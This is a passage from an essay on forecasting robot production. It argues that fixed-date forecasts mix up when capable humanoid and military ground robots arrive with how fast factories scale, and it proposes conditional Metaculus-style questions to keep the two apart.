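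The question about ground vehicles comes closest to a pure test of production speed, because armies already use these machines. Ukraine alone deployed about 15,000 in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. To get from 30,000 to a million by 2030, the number would have to multiply by 2.4 each year, or by 2.0 if Russia also deployed 30,000 in 2026. American fighter production grew faster than that, and recent shell production grew more slowly. A 25% chance therefore seems reasonable, especially since the war might end first.

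Manufacturers already make far more than 5,000 four-legged robots a year, so supplying that many to an army should be easy. It is much less certain that soldiers would find them useful.

### Why fixed dates mix the stages

Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* asks whether Tesla will make at least a thousand identical humanoids before 2028. The robots must also walk, pick up objects and carry things without direct human control. A "no" could mean that Tesla built too few robots or that people were still operating them. In June 2025, 151 forecasters gave a 10% chance of "yes". Now that the production line is running, the number of robots looks like the easier condition to meet.

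A question about sales has the same problem. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sales for domestic tasks before 2031. They could have expected either factories to scale up slowly or the threshold to come late. Their estimate is far below the 75 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière get by extending current production trends to 2031, although they call that extrapolation speculative.

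Suppose two people each give a 20% chance that the world will make 10 million humanoids in 2030, and both think this requires capable robots by the end of 2027. One gives an 80% chance that the robots arrive in time and a 25% chance that factories then expand fast enough. The other gives 25% and 80%. If capable robots appear in December 2027, the first person should raise the forecast to 25% and the second to 80%, a difference that nobody could have predicted from the original 20% forecasts alone.

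A conditional question would bring out the difference:

> Suppose a single robot model, without retraining for each task, performs at least 12 of the 14 tasks on Rivière and Denain's readiness scale at "validated in lab" or higher before 2032. What will be the ratio of two-armed general-purpose robots delivered by manufacturers in the third year after this happens to those delivered in the year before?

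Metaculus would need to name an independent judge for the tasks and a source for the delivery figures, and cancel the question if no robot met the condition. Counting both wheeled and legged robots would keep a change of design from distorting the result. Asking for a ratio makes the answer depend much less on the industry's size at the threshold. Someone who expects production to double every year would answer 8, and someone who expects it to grow 3.5-fold a year would answer about 43, whatever date each expects for the threshold. Metaculus could ask for that date in a separate question.

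Conditional forecasting questions are rare. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that prediction markets have to refund everyone if the condition fails, and that these questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. AI forecasters could answer thousands of them cheaply. These forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is now testing them with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

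Separating the stages would also help forecasters correct their past errors. Top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it went on to solve one. Production targets have more often been too optimistic, as with the US Army's shells and Tesla's start date for Optimus. Someone who moved a fixed-date robot forecast earlier to correct for underestimating AI could end up assuming faster factories as well.
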